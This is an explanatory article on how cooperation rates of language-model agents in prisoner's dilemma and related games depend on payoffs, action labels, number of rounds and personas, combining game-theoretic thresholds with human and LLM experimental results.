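# How cooperation among AI agents depends on payoffs, available strategies and the number of rounds

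## Measuring cooperation between AI agents in a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. It models such a situation as a game, which specifies the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. Economists and psychologists have long used games to measure cooperation among people. Since about 2023, researchers have run the same games with AI agents, mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies now deploy these models as agents that negotiate and buy for users, and these agents will often meet one another. A game reduces such a meeting to a few choices that an experimenter can count.

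Experimenters usually measure an agent's cooperation rate, the share of its decisions in which it chooses the cooperative action. They must first set the payoffs, the available actions and the number of rounds, and different settings might produce a different rate.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The name comes from a story about two suspects questioned separately, in which cooperating means keeping silent and defecting means confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the standard names of the four payoffs. Each player receives the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker payoff S. The most common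 values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980. In each cell below, the first number is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting scores higher in both cases, and the other player has the same payoffs, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The same is true of any four payoffs in the order T > R > P > S (here 5, 3, 1 and 0). Experimenters usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which matters when the game repeats, so that two players who always cooperate (3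 points each per round here) do better than two who take turns exploiting each other (2.5 on average).

In the repeated game, the same two players play multiple rounds and see what happened in earlier ones. A player can answer a defection with a defection, and the prospect of this gives even a selfish player some reason to cooperate. That reason is stronger when the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows the current one, is higher. The stopping probability is w = 1 − δ. If the experimenter instead tells the players in advance which round is the last, a selfish player who reasons backwards from that round has no reason to cooperate in any round.

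The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor larger than 1 but smaller than n and divides it equally among the players. If four players have 10 points each and the pot is doubled, each contributed point returns half a point to every player, so the contributor loses half a point. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20 points, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps all 10 points while the other three contribute theirs ends with 25. The cooperation rate in this game is usually the share of the endowment that players contribute.

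### Two kinds of agent

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that most later experiments follow in some form. The experimenter puts the payoff table into sentences, adds a record of the rounds so far, asks for the next move, and sends this text to the model. The model replies with the name of an action. A program then works out the points, adds the round to the record, and sends the updated text. The model's parameters are fixed by training and do not change during the game, and this text is usually the only information carried over from one round to the next.

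A reinforcement learner is a program with a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation, such as the pair of moves in the last round. It starts with an arbitrary policy and plays many thousands of rounds. After each round, an update rule makes actions that brought high payoffs more likely. Changing the payoff table during training therefore produces a different agent, whereas changing the table in a language model's prompt gives the same agent a different text.

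Some experiments present the game to a language model as text and also train the model with rewards from playing it. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such experiment, in which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used reinforcement learning to further train a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with rewards they built from moral theories.

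### One ten-round game, from prompt to cooperation rate

Pal and colleagues also had five language models play ten-round games against each other, and they printed the prompt in full. It first says that the model is interacting with another agent and that "The interaction lasts 10 rounds." It then gives two options, L and R, and says that both agents choose without knowing the other's choice. Four sentences list the points for each combination: 3 each if both choose L, 1 each if both choose R, and, if they choose differently, 5 for the agent that chose R and 0 for the other. The prompt also says that the model's final reward is its total over all rounds and that this is round 1, and it asks for a single character with no explanation. L is the cooperative action, but the prompt does not use the word "cooperate".

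Both models receive this text, and each answers before learning the other's move. From round 2 on, the prompt also includes a line for each earlier round with both models' choices and the points they earned, so the round 10 prompt has nine of these lines. After round 10, the models have given twenty replies, ten each.

In an invented example, both models cooperate by choosing L in all ten rounds, except that the first defects by choosing R in round 4 and the second does so in round 5. Each model therefore has a cooperation rate of 0.9. Each earns 29 points, with 24 from the eight rounds of mutual cooperation and 5 from the round in which it defected. Some papers also report the share of rounds in which *both* models cooperated, which is 0.8 here. The twenty decisions come from one dyad and count as one independent observation, because the models respond to each other's choices.

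At nearly every line of that prompt the experimenters could have done something else, and other experimenters have.

*Payoffs.* Pal and colleagues used Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Akata and colleagues used 10, 8, 5 and 0, which also make a prisoner's dilemma but give less reason to defect. Defecting on a cooperator earns a quarter more than mutual cooperation, compared with two thirds more under Axelrod's payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presented the payoffs as penalties in a criminal interrogation and instructed the models to keep their total low. In its baseline version, the penalties ranged from 0 for the lone defector to 10 for the lone cooperator.

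Nearly all of these experiments offer two actions, but they name them differently. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) used the colours blue and yellow so that the models would not recognise the game from its vocabulary. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, drew a new pair of neutral letters for each game and shuffled the order of the options. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) instead named the iterated prisoner's dilemma in the prompt and had models answer "cooperate" or "defect", which gives a model trained on textbooks about the game much more to draw on.

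The number of rounds and what the agent is told about when the game ends are separate settings. In a second version of their game, Pal and colleagues told the agent that the interaction lasts "at least 10 rounds", which removed the known end, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the model reads after every round that there is a 70 per cent chance of another, but every game runs for thirty rounds. If that chance were real, a game would last between three and four rounds on average and would be very unlikely to reach round 30.

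The experiments differed in the opponents each model faced and in how much of the past it could see. Pal and colleagues paired each of their five models with the other four and with a copy of itself. Han and colleagues paired each model only with itself. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used fixed programs as opponents and showed the model at most the ten most recent rounds. In the colour experiment, the opponent stayed the same throughout in one condition and changed from round to round in another.

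Other experimental choices do not appear in the prompt. One is the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's replies. Pal and colleagues set it to zero for the models that took it as a setting, while Affonso used 1.0. Another is how to handle replies that a program cannot read. Han and colleagues asked again up to twice and then recorded a defection, so any error from this rule lowers the measured cooperation rate. They also required that the rule apply to no more than 2 per cent of decisions in a collection run, which keeps the error small. Such a rule is harmless when the experimenter states it, but two laboratories with different rules could report different cooperation rates from identical replies.

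### Five named strategies on one sequence of moves

A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of play. Five strategies recur in this literature. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore the history. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. *Win-stay lose-shift*, which some papers call Pavlov, also cooperates first, then repeats its last action if that action earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S.

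Suppose the other player follows a six-round script, C D C C D C, where C means cooperate and D means defect. The five strategies respond as follows.

| Strategy | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Other player's script* | *C* | *D* | *C* | *C* | *D* | *C* | |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | 6/6 |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | 0/6 |
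| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | C | D | 4/6 |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D | D | 2/6 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | D | C | 3/6 |

In the last row, the win-stay lose-shift player cooperates against a defection in round 2, earns 0 and switches to D. Defecting earns 5 in each of rounds 3 and 4, so the player stays with D. In round 5 both players defect and the payoff is only 1, so the player switches back to C in round 6. Grim trigger makes the same moves for the first five rounds but still defects in the sixth.

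Researchers use these rules as opponents whose behaviour they know exactly, as Affonso did with thirteen such programs for the prisoner's dilemma. They also use the rules to describe a model's play, but different rules can produce the same play. Against an opponent that never defects, every rule in the table except always defect cooperates in every round, so the cooperating rules cannot be distinguished however many rounds are played. Han and colleagues therefore claim only that a ten-round record resembles one of the rules.

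In the main part of their work, Pal and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by asking each model directly what it would do, rather than waiting for a game to produce each situation. They asked fifty times per situation, covering the first round and each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The answers give five probabilities of cooperating. For tit-for-tat, these are 1 in the first round, 1 after mutual cooperation, 0 after being exploited, 1 after exploiting the other player and 0 after mutual defection. If the model really does look back only one round, one can calculate from these probabilities how it would fare against an opponent it has never played.

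### Does the rate belong to the agent or to the set-up?

A strategy's cooperation rate depends on its opponent and can also depend on the number of rounds. Over ten rounds against always cooperate, tit-for-tat has a cooperation rate of 100 per cent. Against always defect, it cooperates only in the first round, so its rate is 10 per cent over ten rounds and 1 per cent over a hundred. Win-stay lose-shift alternates between cooperating and defecting against always defect, so its rate is 50 per cent at either length. Tit-for-tat follows the same rule in all three of its games, but its rate changes because the rate summarises what the rule did in one particular game.

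A low cooperation rate may mean that an agent is disposed to defect, or that a reciprocating agent met a defector. With language models, the wording of the prompt or the size of the numbers may also have affected the reply. Han and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on one payoff table and one summary figure, because a reader then cannot tell a stable property of the model from an artefact of the payoffs and framing. Affonso goes further and treats cooperation rates as signs of a "strategic personality" that a model acquires in training and brings to its dealings with others. That may be right, and the tests cover 38 games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. But Affonso also registered conditions with other cover stories, stated goals and personality instructions and did not run them at scale, so it is unclear whether the claim holds when those features change.

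*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that the instructions heavily influenced play, so it tested several versions in a pilot and kept the most consistent one. Choosing a prompt this way gives a steadier result, but it leaves out of the main results the variation a reader would need to judge how far that result generalizes.

The alternative is a robustness sweep, a set of runs in which the experimenter systematically varies features of the game to see whether a finding about cooperation holds. In the ten-round prompt above, the experimenter can change the four payoffs, the sentence about the game's length, the options or the opposing program while keeping the rest fixed. Using new letters for the two actions or multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the incentives unchanged. But raising T alone makes defection more tempting, so even a perfectly consistent,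 self-interested player might have good reason to behave differently.

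## What theory says should change behaviour and what should not

Game theory can predict, before an experiment is run, how a change to the game should affect the cooperation rate. If the change leaves the incentives as they were, the rate should stay the same. If the game is still a prisoner's dilemma but cooperation becomes easier or harder to sustain, theory predicts whether the rate should rise or fall. If R (the payoff for mutual cooperation) is raised above T (the payoff for defecting against a cooperator), the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and predictions for that game no longer apply.

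A written prediction should state what changes, what stays fixed, what is measured and the expected effect. An example is "With T = 5, R = 3, S = 0 and a continuation probability of 0.75, raising P from 1 to 2 will lower the cooperation rate in the first round." The example uses first-round choices because later choices also depend on what the other player has done.

### Changes that leave the game the same

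A positive affine transformation replaces each payoff u with au + b, using the same a and b for all four payoffs, with a greater than 0. If a player believes that the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating earns pR + (1 − p)S on average and defecting earns pT + (1 − p)P. The transformation multiplies both averages by a and adds b to both, so the larger one stays larger. This holds for every p, so the player's best response to any belief stays the same, and so does every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. The same is true in a repeated game if the players' moves do not affect the number of rounds, because b then adds the same total to every course of play.

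Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proves that no other formula for changing payoffs preserves best responses in every game. Keeping the payoffs in the same order is not enough. Squaring 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives 25, 9, 1 and 0, which keeps the order T > R > P > S. But two players who take turns exploiting each other now average 12.5 points a round, more than the 9 they would get from mutual cooperation.

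Adding a constant to only some outcomes is an easier mistake to make. If the experimenter adds 2 points whenever the other player cooperates, the payoffs become 7, 5, 1 and 0. Defecting still earns 2 points more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so the choice in a single round is the same as before. The choice in repeated play changes because mutual cooperation now earns 4 points a round more than mutual defection, up from 2, so a defector has more to lose.

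Most of the evidence from people agrees with the prediction of no effect. *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation* reported more cooperation when a reward was written as 300 cents than when it was written as 3 dollars. Kagel and Schley (2013), in *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, could not replicate this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data of 15 papers and found that neither the scale of the payoffs nor a constant added to them had a statistically significant effect on first-round cooperation. Han and colleagues cite other work in which the size of the stakes did affect people's behaviour, though usually modestly.

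The zero prediction also assumes, as Han and colleagues state, that the agent cares only about the stated payoffs and that its choices don't depend on how the numbers look. Suppose an instruction to be cooperative works like a bonus of 3 points for each cooperative move. In a single round with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains at most 2 points, so the agent cooperates. If the payoffs are multiplied by ten, defecting gains 10 or 20 points, so the agent defects. Both choices are consistent with the same preferences, because the bonus stayed at 3 while the payoffs grew. The crime story and the personality instruction in the prompts of Han and colleagues could act in this way.

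Concern for the other player does not break the invariance if the agent puts a fixed weight on the other's points, since those points grow too. However, such concern can turn the game into something other than a prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that values each of the other's points at more than two thirds of one of its own does better by cooperating whatever the other does, at every scale. A scale effect therefore shows that something besides the relative sizes of the payoffs influenced the choice. It could be a fixed consideration like the bonus or a reaction to the digits themselves, and the experimenter cannot tell which from the effect alone.

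### When cooperation can sustain itself

If each round is followed by another with probability δ, the game lasts N = 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 2 rounds at δ = 0.5 and 4 at δ = 0.75. Suppose a player chooses between grim trigger and always defect to get the highest expected total. As just shown, subtracting P from every payoff doesn't change which strategy is better, and it makes each round of mutual defection worth zero. The table gives the expected totals after this subtraction.

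| | Other plays grim trigger | Other plays always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **You play grim trigger** | N(R − P) | S − P |
| **You play always defect** | T − P | 0 |

Two grim-trigger players cooperate throughout, so each gains R − P per round over mutual defection for N expected rounds. When an always-defect player meets a grim-trigger player, the defector gains T − P in the first round and the grim-trigger player loses P − S. Both defect from then on, so neither gains or loses anything further relative to mutual defection.

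Suppose you are sure that the other player uses grim trigger. Cooperating is worthwhile if N(R − P) ≥ T − P. Replacing N with 1/(1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Waiting to defect later does not help, because the expected number of remaining rounds is N at every point in the game. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because neither player gains by cooperating alone once both are defecting. Strategies that remain best responses to each other after every history form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Grim trigger is the harshest punishment, so below this threshold no pair of strategies can sustain mutual cooperation in every round. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5, or 2 expected rounds.

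The sucker payoff S does not appear in that condition, because a player who is sure of the other's cooperation has no need to consider it. A player who is unsure does. Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to use either of the two strategies. Averaging each row of the table, grim trigger does at least as well as always defect if N(R − P) + (S − P) ≥ T − P, which simplifies to N(R − P) ≥ T − S, or

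δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold for the probability of another round is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, or 2.5 expected rounds. If the probability is between 0.5 and 0.6, two players who trust each other can sustain cooperation, but a player who thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will always defect does better by defecting.

The same table yields a graded measure, which Dal Bó and Fréchette call the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. It is the probability of facing grim trigger at which a player would be indifferent between the two strategies:

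(P − S) / [N(R − P) − (T − P) + (P − S)].

The measure applies above the equilibrium threshold; below it, Dal Bó and Fréchette set the value to 1. Pal and colleagues tested stopping probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The required probabilities are 0.5, 6, 14 and 100 per cent respectively. Pal and colleagues expected cooperation to fall steadily as the stopping probability rose. By this calculation, most of the fall should come between 0.2 and 0.5, so a model that barely reacts to the three smaller values is still largely consistent with the theory.

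Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs using a single parameter x, with R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x. These are the payoffs of a game in which each player can give up x points so that the other gets 10, with x then added to every payoff. The equilibrium threshold is x/10, the points a cooperator gives up divided by the points the other player gets, and the risk-dominance threshold is 2x/(10 + x).

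| x | Equilibrium threshold | Expected rounds | Risk-dominance threshold | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 19 |

At x = 0 a player gives up nothing by cooperating, and at x = 10 mutual cooperation earns no more than mutual defection, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma at either end. The ratio of cost to benefit also appears in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studies language-model agents that meet a new partner each time. If all agents can see each other's past conduct, an equilibrium with cooperation exists when the discount factor, which plays the role of δ, is at least the cost divided by the benefit.

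Above the equilibrium threshold, mutual cooperation in every round is an equilibrium, but not the only one. Always defect is a best response to itself at any δ, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain in equilibrium any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than P. A self-interested agent that defects at δ = 0.99 therefore does not contradict the theory. Below the threshold, no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round, but some equilibria can still include cooperation. For example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players can take turns, one cooperating while the other defects, if δ is at least 0.25 and both defect permanently after either skips a turn to cooperate.

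### Predictions for particular changes

An experimenter who knows both thresholds can work out the predicted effect of most changes to a payoff table in a minute or two. Each row below shows a change to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Change | T, R, P, S | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Predicted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | |
| Multiply by 10 | 50, 30, 10, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Same |
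| Add 10 | 15, 13, 11, 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Same |
| Lower T to 4 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Higher |
| Raise P to 2 | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Lower |
| Lower S to −5 | 5, 3, 1, −5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Lower if players are unsure of each other |
| Raise R to 6 | 5, 6, 1, 0 | | | Different game (stag hunt) |
| Raise S to 2 | 5, 3, 1, 2 | | | Different game (snowdrift) |

The sample prediction follows from the row that raises P to 2. At a continuation probability of 0.75, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium but is no longer risk-dominant. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player must now believe that the chance of meeting a cooperator is at least 67 per cent, up from 20 per cent.

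Lowering S is useful because it separates the two thresholds. If cooperation falls, the agents are behaving as though they might meet a defector. The evidence from people is mixed. The pooled data of Dal Bó and Fréchette show less first-round cooperation when the loss from being exploited is larger. Gächter and co-authors varied one payoff index at a time in two studies and found that temptation reduced cooperation but risk had no significant effect.

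In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best response to a cooperator even in a single round, and in the snowdrift game each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Adding a third action to a game can create new equilibria.

The thresholds also differ between published studies, which makes their results hard to compare. Akata and colleagues use payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, which give an equilibrium threshold of 0.4 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.7. Compared with 5, 3, 1 and 0, these payoffs make cooperation easier to sustain between players who trust each other, but harder to start without that trust. The baseline game of Han and colleagues uses penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which give thresholds of 0.33 and 0.6. All these thresholds apply to games in which the players do not know which round is the last.

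### Why a known end predicts defection in every round

In any prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the prediction is that both players defect in every round, however many there are. The argument is called backward induction. In the last round there is no later play to influence, and defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so both defect regardless of what happened earlier. A move in the second-to-last round therefore can't change what follows, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

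In a game of ten announced rounds, backward induction predicts zero cooperation whether the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 or 4, 3, 1 and 0. It therefore gives no predicted direction for a robustness sweep across these payoffs. An experimenter who wants one has to hide when the game ends or use a different theory.

The argument is also much stronger for the last rounds of the game than for the first. Pal and colleagues point out that defecting in the last round is optimal whatever a player believes about the opponent. To justify defecting one round earlier, the player must believe that the opponent will defect in the last round regardless. Each earlier round requires a further assumption about what the players believe about each other's beliefs.

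Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about the other player can undo the chain of backward induction. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) to 1 and the payoff for mutual defection (P) to 0, and write a for the temptation payoff and b for the sucker payoff. The Row player is in fact selfish, but the Column player thinks there is a small probability ε that Row can only play tit-for-tat.

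If Row ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, Column learns that Row is selfish. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both players defect until the end. Row therefore earns at most a, once, by deviating, and nothing afterwards. If Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat, Column remains unsure whether Row is selfish and so has a reason to cooperate. With n rounds left after a cooperative move, Column can expect at least εn + b by cooperating until Row defects. The value of continued cooperation grows with n for both players, while the gain from deviating does not. Kreps and colleagues prove that a selfish Row imitates tit-for-tat perfectly while more than (2a − 4b + 2ε)/ε rounds remain. They also prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so nearly every round of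 a long enough game is cooperative.

The guarantee is weak for the games that people run with language models. Rescaling the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 so that R = 1 and P = 0 gives a = 2 and b = −0.5, so the formula comes to 6/ε + 2 rounds. At ε = 0.1, the proof covers only the part of the game with more than 62 rounds to go. It covers no part of a ten-round game unless ε exceeds 0.75. The bounds are loose, as Kreps and colleagues say. In their example, Column is certain of facing tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round, but the formula rules out defection only while more than ten rounds remain. Cooperation in a short game may therefore be rational, but the theorem does not establish it.

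The kind of doubt matters too. Kreps and colleagues show that the result holds when Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row is unsure whether Column knows. In another version, each player thinks the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. An equilibrium with long cooperation then exists, but so do equilibria without it, and if only one player is in doubt, both defect throughout. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model on people and judged that it predicted their play well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

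People move slowly, if at all, towards the backward-induction outcome of defecting in every round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments with 340 participants and reports a new one. Contrary to the prediction, first-round cooperation was higher in longer games and lower when defecting on a cooperator gained more. The effect of length seems to arise because longer games make mutual cooperation more valuable, rather than because people cannot reason back through many rounds. When the new experiment changed the length but held that value constant, first-round cooperation stayed about the same. With practice, participants learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and then defect, and that round moved earlier from game to game. The paper's simulations suggest that where conditions favour cooperation,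 a good deal of it could survive even long experience.

### How well the thresholds predict human play

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 2,415 people and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability, including some one-shot games. In most of these experiments, each person played several repeated games in a row, usually with a new partner each time. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated in the first round.

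| Repeated game | Below equilibrium threshold | At or above it | Below risk-dominance threshold | At or above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| Seventh | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| Fifteenth | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

Both thresholds separate high from low cooperation, and they do so much better once people have had practice, mainly because cooperation collapses below the equilibrium threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, concluded from their own experiment that cooperation arises with experience only if it can be supported in equilibrium. Equilibrium support is not sufficient, since about half the people above the equilibrium threshold still defected in the first round.

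Risk dominance does not guarantee high cooperation either. In one experiment with a continuation probability (δ) of 0.875, players lost 3.5 times as much from being exploited as they gained from a round of mutual cooperation. Cooperation was risk-dominant, since the threshold for these payoffs was 0.8, but only about a third of participants cooperated at the start of the seventh game. The survey found high cooperation only where δ was far above the threshold or, equivalently, where a player needed very little confidence in the other. A sweep with conditions just on either side of a threshold should therefore show only a modest difference in cooperation.

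People respond more strongly to the continuation probability, δ, as they gain practice with repeated games. From pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 in one game increased first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first repeated game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. A language model that sees a single game in its prompt has had no such practice, although its training text may well include discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. If such a model reacts only weakly to δ, it still resembles an inexperienced person.

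Generous people cooperate more in these experiments, but mainly where theory predicts defection. In one study that the survey describes, participants also divided money with a stranger in a separate task. Those who gave more away cooperated more in the repeated game when no equilibrium supported mutual cooperation. When an equilibrium did support it, the correlation disappeared, and most participants said they cooperated to earn the most points in the long run.

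## Changing the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change the cooperation rate, and increasing what a player gives up by cooperating should lower it. Experiments with language models have found exceptions to both predictions. Rescaling the payoffs raised one model's cooperation rate from about a quarter of its decisions to nine tenths. Another model played the same way over almost the whole range of amounts given up by cooperating.

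### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Han and colleagues tested rescaling on five commercial models. They multiplied the baseline penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest penalty in the prompt ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. Nothing else in the prompt changed with the factor.

The experiment tested every scale in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each agent also received a one-line persona describing it as cooperative or selfish, and neither agent was told the other's. There were ten games for each combination of model, scale, language and the four possible persona pairings, which gave 200 dyads for each model at each scale and 10,000 in total. The game had a known length of ten rounds, so backward induction predicts no cooperation at any scale. The rescaling test does not depend on that prediction, because an agent that cooperates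 anyway should still do so equally often at every scale.

The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each model cooperated. The last column shows the gap between each model's highest and lowest percentages across all ten scales, including 2 and 5, which the table omits.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
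| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 64.4 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 81.5 | 63.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

Some gap between the highest and lowest of ten measurements is inevitable, but in a permutation test, all five gaps were larger than chance would readily produce. Judging from the published confidence intervals, chance alone would give Claude a gap of about 5 points, so its true sensitivity to scale, averaged over personas and languages, may be small. Allowing for chance makes little difference to Grok's gap.

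Cooperation rates changed most at the small scales. Between 0.01 and 0.25, Grok's rate rose by 54 points and GPT's by 21. The payoffs changed much more between 1 and 1,000, but no model's rate at 1,000 differed from its rate at 1 by more than 10 points, and some rates rose while others fell. Grok was still erratic within that range, so its measured change depends on which scales are compared. Its rate was 15 points lower at 100 than at 1, but 6 points higher at 1,000 than at 1.

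The direction of the effect also differed between models. GPT and Grok cooperated more as the payoffs grew, and Qwen cooperated slightly less. In six of the ten pairs of models, the cooperation rates are negatively correlated across the payoff scales. Averaging the five models therefore hides much of the variation. The average cooperation rate has a range of 15 points across the scales, while the range for a single model is 25 points on average.

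Most of the effect was present in the first round, when an agent had seen only the instructions and the payoffs. The range across scales in that round was 76 points for Grok, 37 for Gemini, 31 for GPT and 18 for Claude. Qwen was the exception, with a range of 5 points in the first round and about 11 afterwards. The first-round ranges are somewhat inflated because they rest on fewer decisions, but they rule out the explanation that scale matters only through the way a game unfolds.

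Sensitivity to scale also depended on the language of the prompt. From the smallest scale to the largest, Grok's cooperation in English rose from 14 to 100 per cent, while Claude's in French fell from 65 to 40 per cent. Cooperation varied most across scales in English for every model except Claude. Each figure comes from only 40 dyads, so the smaller differences between languages could be noise. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also describe the payoffs as penalties and then tell the model to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues inherited this flaw from earlier templates and kept it so that their results would be comparable. The wording was the same at every scale, so it does not undermine the scale effect within a language, but it prevents a clean comparison between languages.

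Qwen, Grok and Gemini followed simple rules more consistently when the penalties were tiny. At the two smallest scales, 72 per cent of Qwen's ten-round records matched exactly one of four simple strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift), compared with 54 per cent at the larger scales. The share fell from 45 to 17 per cent for Grok and from 32 to 16 per cent for Gemini. This is evidence against the idea that the models played more randomly when little was at stake, which is what many theories of choice would predict because they include a fixed amount of randomness that has more effect when payoffs are small.

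Han and colleagues also calculated how larger payoffs would affect a simulated population whose members copy more successful neighbours, with some randomness. Larger payoffs strengthen the pressure to copy, and unconditional defectors take over. The language models as a group, by contrast, became less likely to resemble unconditional defectors as the payoffs grew, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

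### Personas that reverse at small scales

The effect is even larger under some personas than on average. The next table gives the approximate cooperation rate under each persona, calculated from the average rates and persona differences that Han and colleagues published. At least one payoff exceeds 1 at scales of 0.25 and above, but none does at 0.01 or 0.1.

| Model | 0.1 or below: "cooperative" | 0.1 or below: "selfish" | 0.25 or above: "cooperative" | 0.25 or above: "selfish" |
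|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 50% | 52% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 51% | 97% | 87% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Grok 4.20 | 14% | 58% | 65% | 95% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3% | 94% | 8% | 76% |

At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when the prompt called them cooperative, but at the two smallest scales they cooperated more when it called them selfish. Gemini's average cooperation rate was almost the same in both ranges, at 74 and 75 per cent, so the average alone would not show that moving from tiny penalties to ordinary ones changed its behaviour.

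GPT cooperated somewhat more as a selfish agent at the smallest scales and about equally under both personas at the others, so its response to the persona did not reverse. Qwen and Grok cooperated more as selfish agents at every scale, Qwen by a very large margin.

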